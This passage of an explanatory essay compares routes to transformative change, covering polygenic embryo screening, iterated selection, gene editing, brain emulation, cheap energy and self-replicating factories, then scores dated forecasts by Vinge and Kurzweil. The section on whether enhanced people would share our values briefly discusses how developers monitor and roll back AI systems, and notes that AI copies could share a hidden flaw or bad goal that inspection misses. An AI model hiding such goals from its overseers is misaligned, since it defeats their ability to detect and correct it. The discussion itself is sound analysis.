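Professional bodies oppose polygenic embryo screening. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not use it at this time. In September 2026 an advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review from May 2026, notes that fertility clinics do not offer the screening as standard care.

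Critics doubt that the scores measure what parents think they are buying. Few people had both taken an intelligence test and had their DNA read, so many researchers used years of schooling instead. The historian Emily Merchant argues in an account from UC Davis that the resulting scores partly reflect childhood wealth and other family circumstances. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* makes the same criticism of polygenic scores in general.

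Comparing siblings largely answers this criticism, because they grow up in the same family and inherit their parents' genes at random. In one test on 4,642 pairs of siblings, a commercial score kept 88 per cent of the predictive strength it had among unrelated people. Its developers had left out data on schooling. However, they kept their algorithm secret, so nobody else can fully check the result.

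That score was also about a third weaker among African Americans and about two-fifths weaker among East Asian Americans, because the training data came from people of European descent. Gusev cites an analysis by Alexander Young and colleagues in which genetic variants that seemed to raise a child's intelligence directly tended to have the opposite association when the parents carried them. Gusev takes this strange result as a sign that unknown biases distort the data. Young has since worked with Herasight and endorsed its research.

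No one has followed selected embryos to adulthood, and the nearest evidence concerns disease. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) found that embryos from the same couple usually differed only modestly in their breast cancer scores.

Selecting for intelligence might also raise the risk of some illnesses. For example, genes associated with education and high IQ are also associated with anorexia. Alexander replies that few parents would regret having a naturally clever child because of that small extra risk, so they should not fear the same risk from selection. He has used two of the companies' products on his own embryos and says his article probably reflects Herasight's view best.

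The ethical objections apply whether or not the scores work. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, warns that parents may form false expectations, treat children as products and stigmatise people who lack the chosen traits. He recommends that policymakers consider a ban, with a possible later exception for serious diseases that begin in adulthood. Cost is another objection, because richer families would benefit first. Alexander expects prices to fall as they did for DNA sequencing, but admits that IVF has hardly become cheaper in 25 years.

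### How much would selection change?

A small rise in average intelligence greatly increases the number of exceptionally intelligent people. If everyone in a generation gained 7 IQ points, the share with an IQ above 145 would more than quadruple, from about 1.3 to 5.7 per thousand. But only 2 to 3 per cent of American babies come from IVF, so if parents selected all of those babies for intelligence, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 10 per cent.

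The effect on ordinary work would be modest even if everyone took part. Alexander cites an estimate that an IQ point is worth about $670 a year in income in today's money, so 6 points would add about $4,000. That is around 6 per cent of a typical full-time American salary, similar to the gain in output from halving the price of energy. Income may not capture the full value of a discovery that others can use, but it can also overstate the benefit to society when one clever applicant just takes a job from another.

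None of this could happen quickly, because a child selected in 2026 would be unlikely to do independent research before the late 2040s. In 2021, Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with a polygenic score, and the company screened only for health. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. They thought much larger changes would require eggs and sperm made from stem cells.

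### Repeated selection and gene editing

With such eggs and sperm, laboratories could select over many generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. The procedure, called iterated embryo selection, would have four steps:

1. Test a group of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine these to make new embryos.
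4. Repeat, and implant an embryo only after the last round.

If each round took six months and added 7 points, five rounds would take two and a half years and add 35 points, or 57 with an ideal predictor. Both point totals are too high, because selection uses up the useful variation and the scores become less reliable as each round reshuffles the DNA. Iterated embryo selection is older than the recent companies. According to a comment on *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, Haley and Visscher described it in 1998, more than a decade before Shulman did.

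The entry *Iterated embryo selection* on the Effective Altruism Forum names step 2 as the main obstacle. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but as of late 2025 nobody had made working human eggs this way. In September 2025, a team in Oregon reported a different method, in which they put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and made them discard half of their chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the 82 resulting eggs developed for six days after fertilisation, and their chromosomes were abnormal. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so the method would not supply the large number of eggs that repeated selection needs.

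It is also uncertain whether the scores would still work far outside the normal range. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found a straight-line relationship between the scores and cognitive and educational measures up to three standard deviations from the average. People with scores that high did one to two standard deviations better than average on those measures. This supports the assumption that genetic effects simply add up among people alive today, but it cannot show what would happen to someone with a score that no living person has.

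Gene editing would avoid the limits of choosing among existing embryos by changing the DNA directly, but a large gain in IQ would take many edits. One of the largest effects in a 2015 study was about half an IQ point per copy of the variant. Half of all copies are already the better version, so an edit made without checking would add a quarter of a point on average. Raising IQ by 15 points would take 60 such edits, and most known variants have smaller effects. Researchers also often do not know which variant in a stretch of DNA causes the effect, and editing the wrong one would achieve nothing.

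Present tools are not safe enough for even one edit to an embryo. Cutting DNA in human embryos has sometimes destroyed large parts of a chromosome, and an edit may reach only some of the cells. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, and he later went to prison. In May 2025 three organisations in the field called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing. A few startups have formed anyway, including Preventive, which says it wants to prevent disease and announced about $30 million in funding that autumn.

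### Would enhanced people share our values?

Some people who fear advanced AI see enhanced humans as a safer way to make progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, has suggested that more intelligent people might find a way to make AI safe. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, however, argued in November 2025 that a transformation led by enhanced humans would be harder to keep consistent with present human values than one led by AI.

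Millidge imagines a large programme that combines repeated selection, editing and artificial wombs. At $100,000 a child, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million highly enhanced people, about as many as are now born in China annually. Everyone else would soon depend on their decisions. He estimates that the technology would take 15 to 30 years to reach wide use, and the children another 20 years to grow up, so the transformation would begin in 40 or 50 years at the earliest.

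He argues that people have little control over a human mind. Developers can record an AI system's internal activity, choose its training data, test copies of it in different situations and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong, none of which parents and teachers can do with a child. Geneticists could try to select for kindness as well as intelligence, but they would have to wait twenty years to learn whether each attempt had worked. People are already known to lie, seek power and plot against each other, and society could not simply switch off a group of brilliant adults who turned out to be ruthless.

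The obvious reply is that enhanced people would still be human, with parents, friends and ordinary emotions, while an AI system might have goals unlike any person's. Millidge answers that the moral values people most want to preserve come mainly from culture and language, which AI systems can learn too. That answer is incomplete because knowing what people value is different from caring about it, and a language model's good grasp of ethics is mainly evidence that it knows.

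Millidge counts human variety as a disadvantage because each enhanced person would need good values separately. Another reply is that this variety makes them unlikely to all fail in the same way, whereas millions of copies of one AI system could share a hidden flaw. The tools for inspecting AI also do not guarantee that developers will recognise a bad goal when they find it.

His standard is also very strict. He observes that people today would horrify many of their ancestors, and that ordinary descendants may drift just as far from us. If so, enhancement might only speed up a change that would happen anyway. His argument is strongest against the huge programme he describes, in which a new group far beyond the human range takes over research and the economy. It is weak against selection that adds 7 points to a small share of births. He also accepts that the long delay would give society time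 to prepare.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. Engineers would scan the brain closely enough to record every neuron and connection, then model how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. If the scan and models were accurate enough, the program should behave as the person would. Engineers could succeed without a theory of intelligence, because they would be copying a brain that already works.

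Emulation is therefore an alternative to designed AI, but it would still produce AGI, since a working copy of an able adult could learn nearly any intellectual job. Hanson assumes that emulations would be conscious, though Seth's theory implies that they might feel nothing.

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) starts from past accelerations in growth. By the estimates he uses, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years in the age of hunting, the farming population doubled every 900 years, and world output came to double every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250 times in the first transition and about 60 times in the second. Another speed-up of the same size would make output double every three weeks to three months. Hanson writes "a week to a month", which is faster than his figures imply. Two transitions are very little evidence for a third,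 especially as the older estimates are so uncertain.

His argument about labour is stronger. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so a technology that replaces workers affects far more of the economy than one that makes energy or manufactured goods cheaper. Machines have so far taken over some tasks and made the remaining human tasks more valuable. Emulations would have roughly human abilities in every area, so once they became cheaper than people, they would take over a great many tasks at nearly the same time.

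Hanson gives three reasons why growth would then speed up:

- Factories could make new workers much faster than parents can raise and educate children.
- The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing.
- Greater use of computers would lead to faster improvements in them.

The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, but he suggests that the millionth copy might cost a few thousand. Suppose the hardware for one emulation costs $10,000 and the emulation earns $50,000 a year after expenses. It pays for itself in about ten weeks. If the owners spend all the earnings on more copies, the number of emulations doubles about every seven weeks.

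This pace could not last, because wages would fall as copies multiplied. If each copy earned only $5,000, the doubling time would be about 17 months. Hanson expects wages to fall until they barely cover an emulation's running costs, far below what a human needs to live, while owners of land and machines grow rich. Growth would also depend on chips, and a modern chip factory takes years to build. However fast emulations could think, output could not double every month unless robots could build such factories in weeks.

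Arnold Kling (2008), another economist, doubts that emulation is possible, because he thinks a brain depends on a lifetime of experience in a particular body. He argues that an emulator that had never lived in his body could not make it catch a baseball. Readers of his post answered that the scan would copy what the brain had already learned, including how to catch. One added that a copy able to learn the skill within a year or two would be impressive enough. These replies answer the baseball example well, though an emulation would still need a real or simulated body that sent it suitable signals.

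### How far brain mapping has come

Maps of brain wiring have improved greatly since Hanson wrote. In 2008 the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, was still the only animal whose whole nervous system scientists had mapped. In October 2024 an international team published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with almost 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In April 2025 another project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 500 million connections. It had also recorded the activity of many of those neurons while the mouse was alive.

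A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. A scan of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a scan of a whole brain would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes, and the errors in the resulting map would still need to be corrected.

An emulation also needs more than a map of the connections, which does not fully show how strong each connection is, how the cells respond to chemical signals or how they change as the animal learns. The roundworm's wiring has been available since 1986, yet by late 2025 no simulation had reproduced its full range of behaviour. A simplified model based on the fly's map has correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, so wiring alone can explain some simple actions.

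The largest brain simulations do not copy any individual's brain. In November 2025, researchers using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku announced a model of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections. They built it from general data on mouse brains, so it holds no particular mouse's memories or skills. Hanson expected fast enough computers and scanners within a few decades, and thought accurate models of every type of neuron might take longer. Progress since 2008 fits that order but does not show when anyone could copy a human brain.

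## Cheap energy and factories that build factories

Cheap energy, cheap raw materials and automated factories do not require new biology or molecular machines, and much of the engineering already exists. Cheaper energy or materials would raise output once but would not keep it growing. Factories that could build more factories without human workers would keep multiplying until something else ran short, but it is unclear whether machines without general intelligence could run them.

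### What cheap energy is worth

Energy spending equalled 5.6 per cent of American output in 2021 and 6.7 per cent in 2022, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. If these shares stayed constant, halving the price of energy would raise output by 4 to 5 per cent, and a hundredfold fall in price would raise it by 31 to 39 per cent. To raise growth from 3 to 9 per cent a year, the price would have to fall by more than half every year, even at the higher share. After eight years, output would have doubled and energy would cost about one 550th of its original price.

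The same calculation applies to solar, fission and fusion power. Fusion fuel would be very cheap, but fuel is already a small part of the cost of nuclear power, and most of the money goes on building the plant.

Assuming a constant share is probably too generous, at least over a few years. American energy spending fell by 9 per cent in real terms in 2016, and its share of output dropped to 5.6 per cent, then the lowest since at least 1970. The EIA attributed the fall in spending entirely to lower prices. People evidently did not buy enough extra energy to offset the lower price. If they bought no extra energy, even free energy would raise output by only about 7 per cent.

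Cheap solar panels would also affect only part of the energy bill at first. *U.S. consumers are spending a smaller share of their disposable income*, from the American oil industry's trade body, API, estimates that electricity makes up about 36 per cent of consumers' energy spending and petrol about 52 per cent. Solar power provided more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy supply in 2025, more than any other source, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. World output nevertheless grew at an ordinary rate that year, 3.5 per cent.

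Raw materials matter even less by this measure. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts mining at only about 1 per cent of output. A hundredfold fall in the price of everything mined, whether from asteroids, the seabed or automated pits, would raise output by about 5 per cent.

### New uses for energy

Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion from the history of world growth as well as the steady American record. In his data, world growth has not been below half its present rate since 1875, except during the Great Depression. The world has gained cars, aircraft and electric power since then, so he thought it would be hard for cheap energy to double the growth rate again.

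The main reply is that abundant energy would have uses that do not appear in today's spending. Aluminium was a luxury metal in the mid-nineteenth century. After two inventors independently discovered electric smelting in 1886, it became cheap enough for saucepans and later for aircraft. Very cheap power might likewise make it cheap to produce fresh water from the sea, metals from poor ores, or food from microbes that live on electricity.

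However, these uses would have to be enormous. Adding six percentage points to world growth would take about $7 trillion of new output in the first year and more in each year after that. Most of these uses also need expensive equipment. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about 35 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Free power would save the 35 cents, but the membranes, pumps and pipes would cost as much as before. The reply is therefore strongest if machines become cheap along with energy.

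### What automated factories would add

One participant in Kokotajlo's discussion expected 90 per cent automation to raise factory productivity tenfold and make world output per head "a few times larger". Manufacturing is about 16 per cent of world output, and the effect depends on how readily factory goods can replace the other things people buy.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is roughly the percentage by which purchases of factory goods rise, relative to other purchases, when their relative price falls by 1 per cent. If factory workers become ten times as productive, total output is multiplied by

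(0.84 + 0.16 × 10^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

or by 10^0.16 when σ is exactly 1.

| What happens to spending on factory goods | σ | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| People buy all goods in fixed proportions | 0 | 1.17 |
| Its share falls | 0.5 | 1.26 |
| Its share stays constant | 1 | 1.45 |
| Its share rises | 2 | 2.44 |

If the shares of income spent on different goods stay constant, the gain is about 45 per cent. The participant's estimate holds only if σ is about 2 or more, meaning that people spend a growing share of their income on manufactured goods as these become cheaper, but in rich countries that share has mostly fallen. Even the 45 per cent gain would raise growth to 9 per cent only if it arrived within about six and a half years, and growth would then drop back.

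### When no step needs a worker

Automating 99 per cent of factory work would raise output per worker a hundredfold. But once every worker was fully occupied, doubling output would still take twice as many workers. If machines did everything, including building the factories, the number of workers would no longer limit output, and the stock of equipment would grow as fast as the machines could build more of it.

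Another participant recalled that Hanson once guessed the next big acceleration would come from fully automated manufacturing. On this account, such automation would plausibly require advanced AI but not AGI. Goods would become much cheaper, production could expand quickly to meet demand, and new products would reach the market sooner.

Kokotajlo doubted that production would stop needing people entirely before AGI, since some of the work needs planning and broad knowledge. One answer was that people could keep doing design and management while machines did production and construction. This is plausible for design, because machines can copy one design any number of times. Human designers would limit how fast products improved, but not how many factories existed. Management is harder to separate from production, since someone has to decide what to do when a delivery fails or a site floods,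 and more factories mean more such decisions.

Automated manufacturing alone, like molecular factories, might not make the whole economy grow fast. If people kept spending 16 per cent of their money on factory goods, and the rest of the economy grew at 3 per cent, factory output would have to double about every 22 months to bring overall growth to 9 per cent. If people wanted all goods in fixed proportions, overall output could not rise by more than about 19 per cent, however many factories there were.

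### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) asks how fast physical production could grow after AI has automated most intellectual work. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the essay a rough note. It describes three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, watching them through cameras and giving advice as they work. Physical output rises about tenfold through more productive workers, better-run firms and the movement of office staff into manual jobs.
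2. Robots replace manual workers and build more robots, whose number at first doubles about once a year.
3. Very small machines take over, and doubling takes days or weeks.

The tenfold gain estimated for the first stage is probably too high. It includes a threefold gain from better organisation, because the best firms are about three times as productive as the average. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 3* cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces, from the same inputs, only about 50 per cent more than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could remove the causes of about a third of the gap between good and bad plants.

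Forethought arrives at its estimate of a one-year doubling time in two ways. In 2022 American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of its equipment and buildings, so factories that made only factories would take about two years to double. Working day and night under better management might cut this to one year. The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the robots would also have to build new factories unusually fast. Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years to account for this, then shortens it to about one because AI would replace the office staff.

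These estimates are very rough, and the essay also gives the initial doubling time as "a few years". By its own figures, the most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years.

Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. It extends this trend to 100 trillion humanoid robots, the number that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power, and gets doubling times from a few days to less than a second. No factory could work fast enough to double the number of robots in under a second, so the trend must break long before then. The calculation therefore gives little support to the claim about days or weeks.

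### Binder's estimate of one year

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*. He used 2017 US government tables showing what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and added the equipment each industry needs. From these he calculated the fastest rate at which the whole economy could expand if AGI and robots did all the work, technology otherwise stayed the same, and the economy reinvested everything it made.

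If factories ran nearly all the time, output would double in about 11 months. Labour costs hardly affect the result, because a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, and factories ran no more than they do now, output would still double in just over two years. If people consumed half of what the economy made, the doubling time would be 20 months.

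Construction delays become more important as growth gets faster. Suppose equipment can make new equipment worth *a* times its own value each year, but every new machine takes τ years to enter service. The growth rate λ then satisfies

λ = *a* × e^(−λτ)

A three-month construction delay raises the doubling time from 8 months to 10 when *a* = 1, and from 25 days to 66 when *a* = 10. With this delay, a tenfold increase in productivity therefore raises the growth rate less than fivefold, and further increases help less and less unless construction also gets faster.

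Other production methods might still reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. Machines designed to last a few years would need less material than ones built for thirty. Some factory methods from 1947 would also be better than modern ones, because they used more workers and less equipment, and robot workers would be cheap. An engineer who commented on the estimate had calculated that shrinking everything in a hypothetical self-copying machine shop fivefold would cut its doubling time to about five weeks. But some processes, such as heating in ovens, do not speed up in proportion when they shrink.

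The economy could not start growing at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, then two years to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors competed for machinery and builders.

### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

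Energy limits Binder's automated economy more than anything else. With present solar technology and robot labour, a power system would take about 1.6 years, its energy payback time, to produce the energy needed to build another, including the factories and mines that support it. A system with a payback time of *T* years can grow at a rate of at most 1/*T* per year, so this one would take at least about 13 months to double.

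*The AI industrial explosion part 4* describes a solar power system designed to grow quickly. Its panels are plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, unrolled on the ground and held down with steel staples. They last one year instead of 25, which is enough if the whole system doubles every few weeks. A square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so a panel generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours. Including batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line raises that time to 10.4 days.

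Factories need energy too, and the faster the economy grows, the less each factory will have produced before the next one has to exist. Binder represents this with the equation

10.4λ + 154λ² = 1

where λ is the growth rate per day and the second term is the cost of the factories. Its solution is 0.054 per day.

| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, lines and batteries | 7 days |
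| Energy to build the factories as well | 13 days |
| Time for materials processing and construction as well | 16 days |

Other versions of the design, with or without batteries and long power lines, give 9 to 23 days. Transport delays could extend this to about a month.

The design depends on technology that nobody yet uses at this scale. Its panels need two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material that moisture easily damages. The batteries need a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder worked out much of the design with an AI model, and he warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. He still finds it plausible that the system could generate the energy used to make it in around ten days, because that energy is spread over many materials, so an error in one changes the total only a little.

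The calculation also applies only to energy. Chips, vehicles and robots need longer supply chains, and Binder admits that any of them could be slower to double. In one version of his model, which uses existing technology, the economy doubles in about seven months. Making energy free shortens that only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

### The comparison with fruit flies

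Forethought's case that industry could double in days rests partly on how fast living things reproduce. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their population in days in good conditions, while rats take about six weeks. A reader discussing *The industrial explosion* imagined engineers breeding masses of small creatures like flies, then merging them through metamorphosis into large living robots that could build mines and factories.

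In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) call the comparison weak evidence because nobody knows whether it holds for machines. Flies also eat food that plants have already grown, so their doubling time leaves out energy collection, which accounts for much of Binder's estimate. Algae collect their own energy, and the fastest double every couple of hours, but they cannot generate electricity or send power over long distances. Living things prove that physical systems can copy themselves in days, but not that an industrial economy could.

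Denain and Ho consider Binder's solar study more useful because it works through a particular design. They know of no other public study that combines this kind of engineering with explicit assumptions about future AI.

### Could robots do this without general intelligence?

Binder and Forethought both assume that AI can already do nearly all intellectual work, so neither shows that automated industry could come first. However, Binder assumes more than his calculation requires, because machines would have to mine, smelt, build, machine and assemble, but not replace lawyers, doctors or babysitters.

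Factories that make robots have come closest to building copies of themselves. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build other robots since the early 2000s, sometimes for weeks without anyone on the factory floor. But these robots repeat planned movements with parts brought in from elsewhere, and people design, install and repair the production line. Factories worldwide had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, around 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number would double in eight years.

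Construction is harder to automate because every site is different and conditions change daily. The American power company AES has developed a robot that lifts solar panels into place, but it works alongside a human crew. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine under skilled control can do skilled work. But each machine still needs an operator, so remote control doesn't remove the need for human labour.

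Robots are becoming more adaptable and cheaper. In August 2026 Binder reported that they could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Those jobs are much easier than repairing a smelter. A child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree sells for about $13,500, but companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by the time of Forethought's essay. The recent progress comes largely from the general-purpose methods behind language models, so better robots may not arrive long before AGI.

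Robots might not have to do everything, though. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, provided that everyone moved to the remaining tasks. At one doubling a year, that growth would take just over four years. Specialised machines could therefore transform physical production without general intelligence if they could do about 95 per cent of the work and people could learn the rest. Present robots are far from that, and the last tasks they would have to master to reach 95 per cent are likely to be the repairs and improvised fixes that narrow systems do worst.

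### Limits on growth

Binder's solar-power system would run short of some materials early. Building 100 terawatts (trillion watts) of the new panels would use more than all known reserves of caesium and iodine. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, and a system that doubled every 16 days would go from 18 to 100 terawatts in about 40 days. Iodine also comes from seawater, at a higher cost, and a different panel might not need caesium. Oil is a more immediate problem for an economy that uses present methods, because equipping an economy four times as large would use up most of the oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would make that economy's doubling time closer to two years than one.

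Land sets a firmer limit. Supplying 18 terawatts would take at least 450,000 square kilometres of film, an area about the size of Sweden. Covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times present use. If the film doubled every 16 days, it would grow from the size of Sweden to cover all land in about four and a half months. Growth this fast could therefore last only a few months on Earth, though it would have transformed the economy well before it stopped.

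Computer chips might slow growth sooner. One reader of Binder's first estimate thought advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck, because making them is very complex and new capacity is slow to build, but doubted that this would prevent fast growth. Another thought that only the most advanced chips would be hard to make in much larger numbers. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long delays by expanding chip production. He had not studied the question in detail, and a problem with one kind of machine might not show up in his tables because they include it in a larger industry.

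Permits could delay all of this, because power lines and mines often wait years for approval. The faster of Binder's estimates assume that AGI removes all regulatory delay. He expects regulation to slow growth but not prevent it, since a country that blocked growth would fall behind one that allowed it. The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum made the fair point that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

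The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that demand could also limit growth, because production ultimately needs consumers. If machine owners spent all their income on more machines, output would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Spending would also shift towards whatever still needed people, such as child care, so growth would increasingly depend on the parts of the economy that machines had not improved.

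Binder answers that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double more than three times before people had enough, and governments might go on building weapons long after. The point about child care is harder to answer if growth means the value of everything people buy. Binder avoids it by measuring only physical output, so the economy he describes could double its steel and machinery every year while world GDP grew much more slowly.

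## Dated forecasts that compare the routes

Several forecasters have put dates on both AI and at least one other route, and some of those dates have now passed. The dates for biology and molecular manufacturing have mostly been far too early. The best-known dates for AI fall between 2029 and 2036, so it is too early to score them, though AI has clearly kept closer to its forecast schedule than the other routes have.

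### Vinge's four routes

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote that someone would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. He meant a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's forecast and added his own. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and he prepared the essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored. He expected people to have the means of creating greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he called this event the Singularity. He saw four ways it could happen:

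- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, act as a superhuman intelligence
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the human intellect

In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which he thought the first three of his four routes depended on. The essay therefore gives no separate reason to expect the fourth, biological enhancement, by 2030.

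Experts disagreed about how much hardware a mind would need. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another suspected they might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge expected that if the second group was right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity would never happen. Hardware kept improving, and by 2016 Karnofsky thought affordable computers might already have matched the brain.

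The early end of Vinge's range was correct. The thirty years in his abstract ended in 2023 without a machine generally accepted as superhumanly intelligent, but his wider range runs until 2030. The biological route will almost certainly miss that date, because a child from an embryo selected in 2026 will be about three in 2030.

Vinge also predicted that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain. The prediction is hard to score because he counted ordinary tools as amplification. He thought that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, a programmer who uses a language model also has amplified intelligence, but the amplifier is AI, so the two routes have turned out to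 be less separate than he supposed.

All four of Vinge's routes lead to greater intelligence, so none is an alternative to it. He thought technical progress without superhuman minds would produce only a glut of riches that society would never properly absorb. He gave little argument for this, and the industrial revolution, which transformed civilisation with ordinary human intelligence, counts against it.

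### Kurzweil's schedule

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made more specific predictions, so his record is easier to check. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast three overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He used "robotics" mainly to mean human-level AI.

He made his forecasts by extending exponential trends. He observed that the power of information technology for a given price was doubling about every year, or about a thousandfold in ten years. He expected biology and manufacturing to improve similarly as they became forms of information technology. He accepted that nobody can predict whether one project will succeed, but compared technology as a whole to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict without tracking any single molecule.

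| Development | Date given in 2005 | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 10 quadrillion calculations a second | About 2010 | Reached in 2011 |
| Biotechnology overcomes most major diseases and dramatically slows ageing | 2010s | Not achieved |
| The same computing power costs about $1,000 | 2020 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Effective models of the whole human brain | Mid-2020s | Not achieved |
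| Full molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 | Not achieved |
| Human-level AI | 2029 | Not yet due |
| The Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast was very good, since Japan's K computer reached the target only about a year late. His price forecast was much too optimistic. A graphics card that sold for about $700 in 2020 could do about 30 trillion standard calculations a second, so $1,000 bought less than one two-hundredth of the computing power he expected. Counting the less precise calculations that AI programs often use would narrow the gap but not close it.

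The biological forecast was less accurate. Kurzweil's article *Reinventing humanity* predicted the full effects of the genetic revolution for 2020. That year, McKinsey still described treatments for much of the world's disease as something science might one day provide. The brain forecast was no more accurate, since by late 2025 nobody had fully simulated even a roundworm.

Kurzweil expected that by 2025 nanotechnology would give people cheap table-top devices that could make almost anything, and blood-cell-sized robots that could repair the body from inside. In *The slow road to digital matter*, Richard Jones reviews this forecast and finds the technology still largely unrealised, though he thinks nobody can doubt the huge progress in AI. In 2024, Shvydun and colleagues described atomically precise manufacturing as still at an early stage, with uses mostly in specialised fields.

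These missed forecasts all depended on work that faster computers shorten only in part. Kurzweil was right that the information side of biology would speed up, and reading DNA became vastly cheaper. He cited HIV, which took 14 years to sequence, and SARS, which took 31 days. But a drug still needs years of trials after someone has read the genes and designed the molecule, and a molecular factory needs experiments that few laboratories have a reason to pay for.

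His broadest claim was that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. If so, technology in 2025 should have been advancing more than five times as fast as in 2000. Yet world output grew at an ordinary rate in 2025. Output does not measure all technical progress, but a fivefold acceleration should have had some visible effect on it.

### The 2024 revision

Kurzweil updated his schedule in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) but kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI. He told Science Friday that he first made that prediction in 1999, to general disbelief. He recalls that a conference at Stanford debated it, and that 80 per cent of the experts expected human-level AI to take a century. AI has since advanced much faster than that majority expected, whether or not it meets his date.

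The new book is, if anything, bolder about the 2029 systems. According to Business Standard, it predicts AI that is better than all humans at every skill any human has. It also predicts that solar power will dominate the world's energy supply during the 2030s and that most consumer goods will be free.

The forecast date for full nanotechnology has moved later. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* reports that Kurzweil's book predicts control over the placement of atoms around the 2030s, medical nanobots within a decade after that, and people rebuilding their bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s. Full nanotechnology was forecast to be 20 years away in 2005 and still 6 to 15 years away in 2024.

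The order has also changed. In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology about four years before human-level AI, with each able to help the other. The revised schedule puts nanotechnology after human-level AI. If that is right, nanotechnology would be one of the first things advanced AI built, and would no longer be a separate way to transform civilisation.

### Karnofsky's comparison

Holden Karnofsky made the most explicit comparison between AI and other routes to transformation in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to make AI a priority. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would give at least 1 per cent.

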